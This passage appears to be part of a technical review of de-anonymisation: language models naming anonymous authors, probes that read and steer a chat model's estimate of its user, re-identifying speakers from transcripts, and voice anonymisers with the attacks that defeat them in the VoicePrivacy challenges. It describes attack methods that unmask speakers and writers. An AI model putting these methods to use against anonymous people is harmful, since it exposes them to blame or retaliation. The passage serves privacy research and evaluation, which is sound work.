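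Like the test of GPT-4o on celebrity voices, these tests don't show how often the model names Piper when she isn't the author. One reader of Piper's article suggested that the model tends to name her because she is known for playing this guessing game. Her own results give this some support. When she pasted in chat messages from a friend with little public writing, the model wrongly named Piper and another member of the same group. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's writing habits. Both explanations could be true, and either would mean that people could be blamed for anonymous text they didn't write.

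Newer models aren't always better at identifying authors. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, another LessWrong post, describes a text whose author Opus 4.7 named immediately. Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess, and the author wasn't among its first twenty names. Yet it had recognised the same writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post. Its reluctance may come from refusal training rather than a lack of ability.

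*Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) provides more systematic evidence. A model named the author of 92% of stories and 78% of public reviews when it rated the author as someone it knew well, but below 2% when it rated the author as unknown. This agrees with Piper's finding that the model couldn't name friends who publish little.

People with little public writing are more exposed when the attacker already has a few suspects. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models could pick the author of an anonymous scientific paper from a reviewer's shortlist of guesses, even among specialists in the same field, where human reviewers could not do so reliably. An employer reading an anonymous complaint from a team of eight has a similar shortlist.

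Opus 4.7's explanations were often as unreliable as audio models' explanations for their guesses. The model justified one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film she had reviewed. She thinks this is untrue.

### A chat model's running estimate of its user

A chat model can also use clues about its user without being asked to profile them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal estimate of the user in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with the user in a given role, such as an older adult or someone with little schooling. They then trained linear probes on the chat model's internal representations. The best probes identified age group in 98% of conversations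 held back from training, socioeconomic status in 97%, education in 96% and sex in 94%.

Next the researchers changed the model's estimate by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the representation at ten layers, pushing it towards one group or the other. They compared the resulting answers to 30 questions per trait, and GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly matched the answers to the groups for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its estimate towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

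Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the probe scores cannot show whether the chat model represents its user's traits. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in the same conversations, without any access to the chat model, and it scored 92% to 98%, about as well as the probes. The writers had instructions to make the user's trait show, so a probe could succeed merely because the model's representations preserve the words.

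A small study with real people was inconclusive. Chen and colleagues had 19 volunteers chat with the model about clothes, travel and exercise while a dashboard displayed the probes' output. After six turns, the display was right about age, sex and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 volunteers had at least a college degree, probably all were in the broad "adult" band of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time.

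The altered answers are better evidence, because they show that the model's replies depend on the directions the probes found, and a word-counting classifier can't explain that. But the researchers pushed the representation further than an ordinary conversation might, so the answers don't establish how often the model forms such an estimate by itself, or how accurate it is. One volunteer's experience suggests that the model does form estimates by itself. He had said nothing about his sex, but the display wrongly showed him as a woman, and the model was recommending dresses.

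Newer models show similar effects. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) combined probes with the models' answers and found that stereotyped topics of conversation shifted a model's estimate of its user. For some groups, this happened even after users had stated their group. Shifting the model's representation back towards the stated group reduced the effect.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared answers to the same questions from users of different identities, in areas including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. In some of these areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave Black and white users, or women and men, different answers to more than half the questions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which three models gave less accurate answers to users whose short biographies mentioned little education or poor English.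 The biographies stated these traits outright, so the experiment does not show that models infer them.

### Recognising speakers from transcripts

If words can identify a writer, a transcript might identify a speaker. Voice anonymisation is supposed to leave the words unchanged, so even a perfect system would not stop an attacker who uses them. *You Are What You Say* (Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues, 2025) began with the results of attacks on anonymised speech, in which two speakers remained easy to recognise under three anonymisation systems that work in very different ways. The researchers suspected that the attacks were relying on the speakers' words, the one thing all three systems preserve.

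To test this, they built an attacker that uses only transcripts. They trained BERT, an older Google language model that turns text into embeddings, to give similar embeddings to transcripts from the same speaker. The attacker then compares transcripts the way speaker verification compares recordings. Its mean equal error rate (EER) was about 35%, only slightly higher than that of a standard system using anonymised speech.

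Individual speakers' EERs varied widely around the average. The two speakers who had raised suspicion had EERs of 1.6% and 16.8%, and another speaker's was 50.1%, no better than guessing. In the two evaluation sets, 10 of the 58 known speakers had an EER below 20%.

These figures may reflect the choice of recordings more than how people talk. They come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that the VoicePrivacy Challenges use to test anonymisation. A volunteer typically reads from one book, and different volunteers read different books. A reader's known recordings and the ones to be matched can therefore come from the same book, so an attacker can identify the reader by recognising the book, without learning anything about how the reader talks.

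Gaznepoglu and colleagues' analysis of which words influenced the attacker's decisions supports this objection. The words were religious terms such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics" for the speaker with the 1.6% rate, and "meat", "salad" and "casserole" for the other. The attack failed on the third speaker, whose text had military terms in some passages but not in many others. The researchers attribute the successes to how LibriSpeech was put together and recommend reworking the VoicePrivacy datasets.

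Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, tested the objection by transcribing recordings and having a synthetic voice read the transcripts, so that nothing of the original voice remained. A speaker-recognition system still reached an EER of 34.8% on LibriSpeech. The easiest speaker to recognise was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, an economics book from 1899, and had an EER of only 4.1% in the BERT attack. On spontaneous conversations from another collection, EdAcc, the EER was between 43% and 46%, not far from chance. Much of the apparent leak on LibriSpeech therefore comes from the books.

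Franzreb and colleagues' recogniser, however, was built for sound and had only short stretches of speech. A language model with more text does better. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of podcasts by more than 12,500 speakers. They gave language models about 200 words from one speaker and 20 utterances from a known speaker, and asked how likely the two were to be the same person. When the texts came from different episodes, the two best models, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3, had equal error rates of 25% to 29%.

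Topic could still help there, because the host of a gardening podcast talks about gardening every week. A stricter test compares people within one episode, where everyone discusses the same things. The EER of a method that compares text embeddings rose to 46% on this test, so it had relied largely on topic. The two language models had lower EERs, 32% and 35%. Some of their accuracy may reflect roles, since a host asks questions and a guest answers them, but people's spoken wording seems to carry some information about who they are.

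Traits were harder to infer from these transcripts than identity. When asked whether two speakers from different episodes were of the same sex, GPT-5-mini had an equal error rate of 38% and Llama 3.3 had one of 42%. The models were also somewhat better than chance on accent, but close to chance on age. Software had estimated the trait labels from the speakers' voices. Human listeners agreed with the software on sex in 98% of the recordings they checked, but on age in only 64%, so errors in the labels may hide some ability to infer age.

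Shortening the transcript to 50 words weakened the strongest attackers most, even when they had plenty of reference text from the known speaker. A patient's brief message to a clinic is therefore much harder to identify by its wording than the transcript of an hour-long consultation. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio* (2025) warns that wording becomes a serious weakness of voice anonymisation in interviews, calls and meetings, where one person speaks many times. Attackers can also combine the words with what remains of the voice. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) finds that systems using sound, rhythm and transcripts together recognise speakers better than systems using only one.

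## How voice anonymisation works and what it costs

A voice anonymiser alters a recording so that the speaker can't be recognised but the words stay the same. For example, a patient's phone could anonymise a dictated message so that the clinic hears the same sentences, and ideally the same worried tone, in someone else's voice. Much of the research on these programs uses tests from the VoicePrivacy initiative, a group of researchers that ran public competitions in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

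### A game between user and attacker

VoicePrivacy treats anonymisation as a game between a user and an attacker. The user runs recordings, called trial utterances, through an anonymiser before sharing them. The attacker obtains the anonymised recordings and tries to identify the speaker, using ordinary recordings, called enrolment utterances, of each candidate speaker. In the 2024 evaluation plan, Tomashenko and colleagues give the example of call centres that use outside companies to analyse speech. These companies may need the callers' words and emotions, but not their identities.

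The anonymiser must output sound rather than text, keep the words and emotion, and replace each person's voice with a pseudo-speaker's voice, which may be artificial. In 2020 and 2022, each person kept one pseudo-speaker throughout the test recordings. In 2024, the anonymiser had to process every utterance independently, so five messages from one patient might arrive in five different voices. It was also allowed to give everyone the same voice.

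Panariello's doctoral thesis, *Voice Anonymization* (2025), describes three levels of attacker. An ignorant attacker compares anonymised trial utterances with unaltered enrolment utterances, which works badly because the two sound different. A lazy-informed attacker first runs the enrolment utterances through the same anonymiser. A semi-informed attacker also anonymises a large separate collection of speech and trains a new verification system on it, which can learn to use whatever traces of identity the anonymiser leaves. In one test on women's voices, the equal error rate (EER) was 15.3% for a lazy-informed attacker and 1.9% for a semi-informed one.

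The 2024 Challenge used a semi-informed attacker, who proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker anonymises 104,014 utterances by 921 speakers from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, and trains a verification system on them.
2. The attacker anonymises 438 enrolment utterances by 29 people and averages each person's embeddings.
3. The verification system compares these averages with 1,496 trial utterances by 40 people, 11 of whom are not among the 29.

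The attacker knows how the anonymiser works but not which random choices it made for each utterance.

An anonymiser that replaced every recording with noise would give perfect privacy and be useless. The organisers therefore also measure how well software can transcribe the anonymised speech and recognise its emotion:

WER = (N_sub + N_del + N_ins) / N_ref

UAR = (R_neutral + R_sad + R_angry + R_happy) / 4

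The word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The unweighted average recall (UAR) is the share of recordings the software labels correctly for each emotion, averaged across the emotions. With four emotions, software that labelled every recording happy would score 100% on happy and 0% on the other three, for a UAR of 25%.

Both programs learned only from ordinary speech. In 2022, the organisers trained the speech recogniser on anonymised speech, and some anonymisers then appeared to make recordings easier to transcribe than the originals. Panariello suspects that the recogniser benefited indirectly from the extra data used to build the anonymisers.

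### One anonymiser, step by step

Following a recording through B1, one of six baseline systems that the organisers supplied in 2024, shows how the common design works.

1. **Content.** A network trained for transcription turns the sound into a sequence of embeddings, which should represent the speech sounds.
2. **Pitch.** Another component records how the pitch rises and falls.
3. **Voice.** A third network summarises the speaker's voice in a single embedding.
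4. **Replacement.** The system finds the 200 voices in a pool of other speakers that differ most from the original, picks 100 of them at random and averages their embeddings.
5. **Resynthesis.** A vocoder, a network that generates sound, combines the original content and pitch with the new voice embedding.

This design works only if the speaker's identity is confined to the voice embedding. The attacker's EER was 6.1% on B1's output, barely above the 4.6% on unprotected speech, so much of the identifying information must remain outside the embedding.

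Some information about the speaker remains in the content embeddings. *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?* (Champion, Jouvet and Larcher, 2022) cites a test in which a classifier used such embeddings to pick the right speaker out of 921 with 96.8% accuracy. As with other transcription models, training to recognise words had not removed this information. B1 also leaves the pitch curve unchanged.

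Panariello measured how much each step contributes to privacy in a similar system. For women in LibriSpeech, the EER was 0.5% with the original voice embeddings, 2.5% with the replacements, and 15.0% with embeddings extracted from the finished recordings. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the vocoder, which did not reproduce the voice it was given. Yet 10 of the 16 valid entries in the 2020 Challenge had modified only the replacement step of a system like B1.

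The vocoder probably failed to reproduce the intended voice because it received one person's content and pitch with another person's voice embedding, a combination absent from its training. Its error grew when Panariello moved the replacement embedding further from the original. The error accidentally protected speakers, but this protection was easy to undo. A network trained to recover the intended voice embedding from the finished recording reduced the EER from 15.0% to 3.1%.

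### Squeezing the speaker out of the content

If the content embeddings carry identity, an anonymiser can limit how much information they hold. Champion and colleagues did this by quantisation, replacing each embedding h_j with its nearest list entry e_i, as in the HuBERT codes described earlier:

q_j = argmin over e_i of ‖h_j − e_i‖²

The transcription network learns the list while it learns to recognise speech sounds, so it has to use the few available entries for differences that matter for the words. One such list had 48 entries. A standard American pronouncing dictionary uses 39 speech sounds, so the list had room to distinguish the sounds but little room for information about the speaker.

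They tested the method on LibriSpeech, converting everyone to the same target voice.

| Content features | EER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Basic network, no quantisation | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Basic network, 256 entries | 16.2% | 9.9% |
| Basic network, 64 entries | 21.1% | 12.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0, no quantisation | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 48 entries | 17.5% | 4.5% |
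| wav2vec 2.0, 48 entries, noise added to pitch | 23.4% | 4.6% |

Shorter lists again hid the speaker better but lost more words. Starting from wav2vec 2.0, a much larger speech model, avoided most of that loss. Adding noise to the pitch raised the EER by another six percentage points and hardly affected the words, which suggests that the pitch had been revealing the speaker's identity. Champion and colleagues did not measure how the noise affected emotion.

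Quantisation alone doesn't hide a speaker's timing. Franzreb and colleagues reduced original LibriSpeech recordings to a sequence of speech sounds and their durations, and a speaker recogniser still reached an equal error rate of 23.7%. The rate rose to 30.4% without the durations, so how long people held each sound helped identify them. Much of the remaining identifying information presumably came from the distinctive books they were reading.

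Champion developed the approach further in a thesis, *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), and two of the 2024 baselines, B5 and B6, are based on it.

### The main families and their 2024 results

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in the 2024 Challenge. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the systems and report the results. The table shows some of the entries (marked T) and baselines (marked B).

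| System | Method | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| B2 | Signal processing | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| B1 | Voice conversion | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| T8-2 | Voice conversion | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| B5 | Voice conversion, quantised content | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| T9 | Voice conversion, added emotion features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
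| B4 | Neural codec | 30.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| B3 | Transcription and synthesis, altered pitch kept | 27.3% | 4.4% | 37.6% |
| T8-1 | Transcription and synthesis | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| T8-5 | Random mixture of T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |

**Signal processing** changes the sound by a fixed rule and needs no training. B2 moves the resonances of the throat and mouth by expressing each frequency as an angle φ and replacing it with φ^α. It draws a new α between 0.5 and 0.9 for every utterance. At α = 0.8, a resonance at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and one at 3,500 Hz to about 3,280 Hz. An attacker who trained on such recordings recognised speakers as well as from unaltered speech, presumably because the distortion is regular. The distortion did more harm to automatic transcription.

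B1 and most of the entries use **voice conversion**. T8-2 cuts the recording into short frames and replaces each frame's embedding with the average of the four most similar ones from another speaker's recordings, without using separate embeddings for content and voice. It kept words and emotion fairly well but did little to hide the speaker's identity. T9 blends embeddings from several speakers and adds emotion features from the original recording. Of the systems that followed the rules and had an EER of at least 30%, it preserved both words and emotion best.

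**Neural codecs** represent speech as sequences of whole numbers, or tokens. B4 extracts tokens for the content from the user's recording and tokens for the voice from a pseudo-speaker's. A language model then continues the combined sequence, much as a chatbot continues a text, and the codec's decoder turns the new tokens into speech. T10 uses a codec trained to separate the speaker, words and pitch, and constructs its new voice from an average voice s̄ and a random one ŝ:

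s_anon = α·s̄ + (1 − α)·ŝ

Changing α from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the EER from 36.9% to 40.4% and lowered the UAR from 64.5% to 60.8%.

**Transcription followed by synthesis** discards the original sound. T8-1 transcribes the words with Whisper and reads them out in a synthetic voice. The attacker did no better than guessing, and the speech remained easy to transcribe. But the UAR fell to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected by chance, because a transcript doesn't record whether someone sounded angry. Panariello also reasonably asks why anyone would store such a recording instead of the transcript. B3 adds the speaker's timing and a randomly altered version of their pitch and loudness. Its UAR was only seven percentage points higher than T8-1's, and its EER was 22 points lower, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

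**Random mixtures** choose a method separately for each utterance. T8-5 sends 40% of utterances through T8-1 and 60% through T8-2. Its UAR is about what one would expect from averaging the two systems in those proportions. Its EER of 41.3% is much higher than their average:

0.4 × 49.5% + 0.6 × 6.9% ≈ 24%

An attacker who could tell which method produced each utterance should be able to get close to 24% by recognising speakers in the converted recordings and guessing on the synthetic ones. The official attacker did not manage this, so T8-5 passed the Challenge's highest privacy threshold even though 60% of its recordings went through a method that hides very little when used alone.

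### Six systems above 40%

The organisers set four privacy thresholds, at EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the systems that reached each one by WER and by UAR. Fifteen of the 36 entries reached 30%, and six reached 40%: T8-1, T8-5, T10-2, T12-5, T25-1 and T30-2.

Two of the six systems broke the rules. T10-2 has the best balance of privacy and usefulness of the six, but its team did not anonymise the attacker's training data as required. Each team produces these data with its own anonymiser, and the organisers train the attacker on them. If the data differ from the test recordings, the attacker learns the wrong patterns and the EER may be too high. T25-1 used an emotion recogniser trained on the collection that supplied the emotion test. (One passage in Tomashenko and colleagues' paper names T12-5 instead, but the detailed descriptions and the rankings point to T25-1.) Of the four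 remaining systems, T8-5 had the best UAR, at 47.1%.

The result for T12-5 is also a reason for caution. T12-5 smooths the pitch curve in B5, which raised the EER from 34.3% to 42.8%. The related system T12-6 smooths the pitch and then adds noise, which should hide the speaker at least as well, yet its EER was only 33.1%. The difference may reflect how well each attacker happened to learn more than how much identity remained. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) acknowledges that the 2024 attacker was not the strongest possible, and later attackers did considerably better.

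### Why keeping emotion keeps identity

People express emotion largely through pitch, loudness and rhythm, but their habits in using these features differ. An anonymiser that copies the features to preserve an angry tone may copy the speaker's habits too. In *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024), Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues trained a speaker verification system on emotion embeddings alone and found it "semi-effective". Each of their own anonymisers was good at either hiding the speaker or preserving emotion, but not both.

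Two entries from the telecommunications company Orange differ only in how they set rhythm and pitch. Both reduce speech to quantised content, but T38-1 predicts a new rhythm and pitch, while T38-2 takes them from the original recording. Keeping the original rhythm and pitch raised the UAR from 32.2% to 37.0% and lowered the EER from 28.5% to 15.2%. By these measures, they revealed much more about who was speaking than about how the speaker felt. Keeping them also lowered the WER from 8.2% to 3.9%, so discarding them had made the words harder to recognise.

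An anonymiser can avoid copying the speaker's expression by passing on only the name of the emotion. T25-1 classifies the original recording as, say, angry, then applies the style of an angry recording by someone else. A choice among four emotions amounts to two bits of information, too little to identify anyone. The method depends on a good emotion recogniser, and Cai and colleagues conclude that achieving both aims would require one trained on the same kind of speech. After the Challenge, the team behind T25-1 replaced its recogniser with one that complied with the rules, and the system reached an EER of 42.8% and a UAR of 50.1%, both slightly better than T8-5's. However, a label such as "angry" loses finer differences, such as that between irritation and rage, and a test with four categories can't detect the loss.

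Other researchers have tried to separate emotion from identity inside the model. In *EASY*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extract identity, content and emotion one after another, with constraints meant to stop each from leaking into the others, and report better results than all the baselines. *StreamVoiceAnon+* (2026) describes an anonymiser for live speech. During training, it receives two recordings of the same person in different emotional states and has to reproduce the emotion of one of them, so it can't just copy the other. This training improved privacy and raised the UAR by about a quarter to 49.2%, the best reported for a live system. Preserving more emotion therefore doesn't always reduce privacy, but the UAR is still far below the 71% that the 2024 test found for unprotected speech.

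The averages also don't show which emotions are lost. In 2024, the systems preserved sadness least well. The software recognised almost no sad recordings as sad after T8-1, B3 or any of three other systems had anonymised them. A clinic that anonymised recordings with one of these five systems and then used software to look for signs of distress would miss many distressed patients.

### Women's and men's voices

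On unprotected speech, the attacker's EER was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, which average to the 4.6% in the table. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that men are inherently easier to verify. Panariello's results make this doubtful, because a different, already trained verification system had EERs of 0.5% for women and 0.9% for men on the same LibriSpeech test set. The large gap therefore seems to come from the Challenge's attacker rather than from women's voices. A shortage of female training speakers is an unlikely cause, since the attacker trained on 439 women and 482 men.

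Anonymisers changed the gap between women and men in different ways. With B2 it remained large, with an EER of 7.5% for women and 1.6% for men. It almost disappeared with T8-4, a mixture similar to T8-5, and with the baseline B6, which had an EER of 21.1% for both sexes. T33-2 protected men better, with an EER of 37.0% compared with 23.9% for women. With T17, women had a much higher EER, 34.1% compared with 20.3%, but men had the higher EER on the separate development recordings, 41.4% compared with 36.1%. Each set has only 13 to 16 enrolled speakers of each sex, so a few unusual voices can reverse the result.

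The organisers compare speakers only with others of the same sex, so hiding a speaker's sex does not improve an anonymiser's EER. The Challenge doesn't test attribute inference, so a system could meet the highest threshold and still reveal that the speaker is an elderly woman.

### What the recordings leave out

The privacy results come from LibriSpeech, a collection of clean English audiobook readings whose speakers are unusually easy to identify. Franzreb and colleagues' recogniser had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.4% on unprotected LibriSpeech and 6.5% on spontaneous conversations from EdAcc, a collection with many accents. Its EER on EdAcc fell to 3.0% after they added other EdAcc conversations to its training data. An attacker who trains on audiobooks has an advantage when tested on audiobooks, and may do worse on a phone call.

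The books being read also affect the results. Franzreb and colleagues could identify some readers from the words alone, using a recogniser twice as wide as the Challenge's. The Challenge's own attacker made little use of the words, with an EER of 48.2% on speech that another cascade had transcribed and resynthesised. On EdAcc, wording also gave clues to speakers' backgrounds. Speakers with Irish, American or Jamaican accents had EERs of about 42% when compared with everyone, but above 47% when compared only with people who shared their accent.

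The emotion test uses a different collection, IEMOCAP, with 12 hours of speech by ten English-speaking actors. Nobody in the Challenge measured how recognisable those actors remained when they sounded angry or sad. The EERs were measured on calm, read speech, so they may understate how much of a speaker's identity remains when an anonymiser has to preserve strong emotion.

Everyday recordings are also harder to process. Tomashenko and colleagues cite work in which anonymisers distorted words in noisy, spontaneous speech, and note that the Challenge includes no overlapping speakers, compressed phone audio, children or people with speech disorders. A low WER on audiobooks is therefore weak evidence that a clinic could understand an anonymised message from a hoarse patient on a bad line.

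## How much attackers recover from anonymised speech

The error rates from the 2024 Challenge were measured with one standard attacker, whose design was fixed and whose settings were not tuned, so a determined opponent might do better. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* defines an anonymiser's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it. A measured equal error rate (EER) is therefore only an upper limit on the protection, and each new attack can lower it. To find stronger attacks, the VoicePrivacy organisers launched a second competition in late 2024, in which teams tried to recognise speakers instead of hiding them.

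### Seven anonymisers and eleven teams

The organisers picked three of their own baselines and four entries that had passed the 40% threshold. Entrants received the anonymised trial utterances, and both original and anonymised versions of the enrolment utterances and training speech. They also received a description of each anonymiser and, for the baselines, its code. Of the 41 teams that registered, 11 submitted a total of 55 results. One entry, which used only transcripts, broke the rules because its team had not declared the language model it relied on.

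Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DAST*, list the best results for each anonymiser.

| Anonymiser | EER, standard attacker | EER, best attack in the competition | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 6.8 |
| B4 | 30.3% | 19.6% | 10.7 |
| B5 | 34.3% | 25.5% | 8.8 |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 26.4% | 14.9 |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 22.5% | 17.9 |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.6% | 17.1 |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 27.8% | 14.4 |

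The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. All four entries that had passed the 40% threshold would have fallen below 30%.

The organisers have described the remaining protection in three incompatible ways. Their report on the competition puts the best anonymisers above 25%, which is true of four of the seven. Tomashenko and colleagues write in their later paper on the 2024 Challenge that all seven stayed at 20% or more, which is right except for B4, at 19.6%. The conclusion of that paper puts the four strongest entries below 20%, but the table lists them between 22.5% and 27.8%. Perhaps they meant that the rates had fallen by less than 20 points, which would be correct.

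### How the winning attack works

One team had the best attack on every anonymiser except T8-5. The standard attacker starts with an untrained network and 921 people's anonymised speech, from which it has to learn both what distinguishes people and how the anonymiser distorts it. The winners started with a network that could already tell people apart:

1. They took a speaker-verification network called ResNet34 from WeSpeaker, an open-source toolkit. It had learned from ordinary speech.
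2. They froze its weights and added a few new ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).
3. They trained only the new weights on speech from the target anonymiser, labelled with the original speakers, so that the network adjusted to whatever differences between people remained.
4. They used the adapted network to score how likely each trial utterance was to come from each enrolled speaker.

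LoRA replaces a layer's weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 weights. If B is 512 by 8 and A is 8 by 512, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers, about 3% as many. The network has little room to memorise its training speakers, and it keeps most of what it knew about voices.

The team that won on T8-5 improved how embeddings are compared. Its paper, *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024), reports a reduction of 14.71 points. The team trained one network on a mixture of datasets to produce the embeddings. It then used anonymised speech to fit a statistical model of how much embeddings vary between recordings of one person and how much they vary between people. Differences that often occur within one person's recordings therefore count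 for little in the comparison. The statistical model contributed more than the changes to the embeddings did.

Some of the improvement in the competition came from starting with a weak standard attacker. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) found that this attacker's training did not converge properly under the official settings, so they lowered the learning rate and trained for longer. In *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) warn that a poorly trained verification system makes an anonymiser look better than it is.

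T12-5 is probably an example. Its official EER was 42.8%, but Bakari and colleagues report 33.2% for the standard attacker. An earlier paper, *SegReConcat* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2025), reports 32.8% with a larger version of the same network, trained until it stopped improving. Both figures are close to the 33.1% for T12-6, the related system that had seemed puzzlingly worse. More than half of the winning attack's 17-point reduction in T12-5's EER may therefore have come from correcting a bad training run.

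### Habits that survive a new voice

Anonymisers mainly replace a voice's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people who say the same word at the same pitch and speed. They often leave the speaker's timing unchanged. Franzreb and colleagues had already found that removing durations made speakers harder to recognise, but the length of a sound also depends on its neighbours. English speakers hold the vowel in "cad" longer than the one in "cat", so a speaker's average durations partly reflect which words they read. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) therefore built embeddings from durations in context and based new attacks on them in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*.

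Bakari and colleagues tested what they call non-timbral cues, which include rhythm, intonation, accent and speaking style. They converted more than a million recordings of celebrities, each to a voice chosen at random from 99 others. The converter kept the original timing frame by frame. They then trained verification networks on the converted recordings, using the original speakers' names as labels. Because the new voice was chosen at random, it gave no information about the original speaker, so a network could succeed only by using cues that the conversion had preserved.

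This training made the networks worse on unprotected speech, raising the EER of one based on WavLM, a large speech model from Microsoft, from 0.4% to 7.8%. It did, however, improve results on anonymised speech. When the attacker had anonymised the enrolment utterances but had not trained on the anonymiser's output, the EER fell from 44.5% to 32.0% on B4 and from 44.8% to 34.7% on B3. Training on converted audiobooks instead of converted celebrity interviews lowered the B3 figure to 28.1%.

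The advantage disappeared once both networks had trained on B4's output, with EERs of 14.5% and 14.8%. An attacker who trains on anonymised speech apparently learns to use these cues anyway. The experiment can't isolate how much each habit contributes, and Bakari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original timbre may have survived the conversion. A separate study, *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026), examines accent.

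The choice of network made a larger difference than the special training. Against B5, the standard attacker had an EER of 34.3%, while a WavLM network first trained on ordinary speech had an EER of 22.5%. The standard network was designed for unprotected voices, in which timbre is the best clue. WavLM represents longer stretches of speech and may capture a person's speaking habits better.

The words spoken can also help attackers identify a speaker. *VoxATtack* (2025) uses a transcript along with the sound. In the comparison by Arefeen and colleagues, it beat the competition's best attack on four of the seven anonymisers and did worse on the other three. The test recordings are audiobooks, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the book.

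In *SegReConcat*, the researchers tried to make their network attend to short-range habits by cutting each anonymised recording into words, shuffling them and attaching the result to the original. The EER on T8-5 fell from 38.6% to 25.3% when they also masked parts of the sound during training. The shuffling may not have been responsible. Training on shuffled speech alone didn't help, and arranging the words by similarity worked no better than a random order. The researchers report no test with an unshuffled copy attached, so the improvement may have come from the longer recordings. The method weakened the attack on B5 and T12-5.

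### Practising on other people's converters

An attacker who adapts to one anonymiser has to adapt again for the next. DAST, an attack by Arefeen and colleagues, avoids much of this work by training a network to recognise speakers whose voices have been altered by many different voice converters. The network should therefore do well against an anonymiser it has never encountered, because anonymisers and voice converters do nearly the same thing to a recording and differ mainly in why people use them.

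DAST receives each recording in two forms, as measurements of 80 frequency bands and as embeddings from WavLM. A separate encoder processes each, and the network multiplies their outputs number by number before producing a speaker embedding. Training has three stages:

1. The network learns to distinguish 5,944 people from more than a million ordinary recordings.
2. It learns to recognise 1,172 audiobook readers in 2.6 million recordings, made with eight voice converters.
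3. It trains on speech from the target anonymiser. The researchers used either all 104,014 recordings or a tenth of each person's, which makes about 10,400.

The table compares DAST with the WavLM network that Bakari and colleagues trained first on ordinary speech and then on each anonymiser's output.

| Anonymiser | WavLM network | DAST, stages 1 and 2 only | DAST, 10% of target data | DAST, all target data |
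|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 17.5% | 21.4% | 17.9% | 15.7% |
| B4 | 14.5% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| B5 | 22.5% | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| T8-5 | 22.8% | 30.5% | 26.6% | 25.9% |
| T10-2 | 32.2% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| T12-5 | 23.9% | 27.8% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| T25-1 | 24.1% | 29.9% | 23.9% | 20.8% |

Most of DAST's success against unfamiliar anonymisers comes from its second stage. With the first stage alone, its EER was above 43% on every system but T10-2. After the second stage, still without training on the target system, it did better on all seven systems than the standard attacker did after training on 104,014 of the target's recordings.

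DAST with a tenth of the target data beats all earlier attacks on six of the seven systems. Arefeen and colleagues write that it does so on all seven, but on T8-5 its 26.6% is slightly worse than the competition's 26.4%. T8-5 was also not completely new to the attack, because one of the eight converters uses the nearest-neighbour method through which T8-5 sends 60% of its recordings. Arefeen and colleagues nonetheless describe the converters as entirely separate from the seven anonymisers.

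The other 40% of T8-5's recordings are transcripts read by a synthetic voice, which probably limits any attack that relies on the voice. An attacker who recognised every speaker in the converted recordings but could only guess on the synthetic ones would be wrong on half of that 40%, for an EER of about 20%. Bakari and colleagues' network came close, at 22.8%. T8-5's remaining protection seems to come from the synthetic recordings, which remove the speaker's emotion as well as the voice.

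The pitch smoothing that T12-5 adds to B5 gave no measurable extra protection against the full DAST attack, although it had seemed to hide speakers better. Under that attack, the two systems have nearly the same rate, 18.9% and 19.2%.

### The collapse of T10-2

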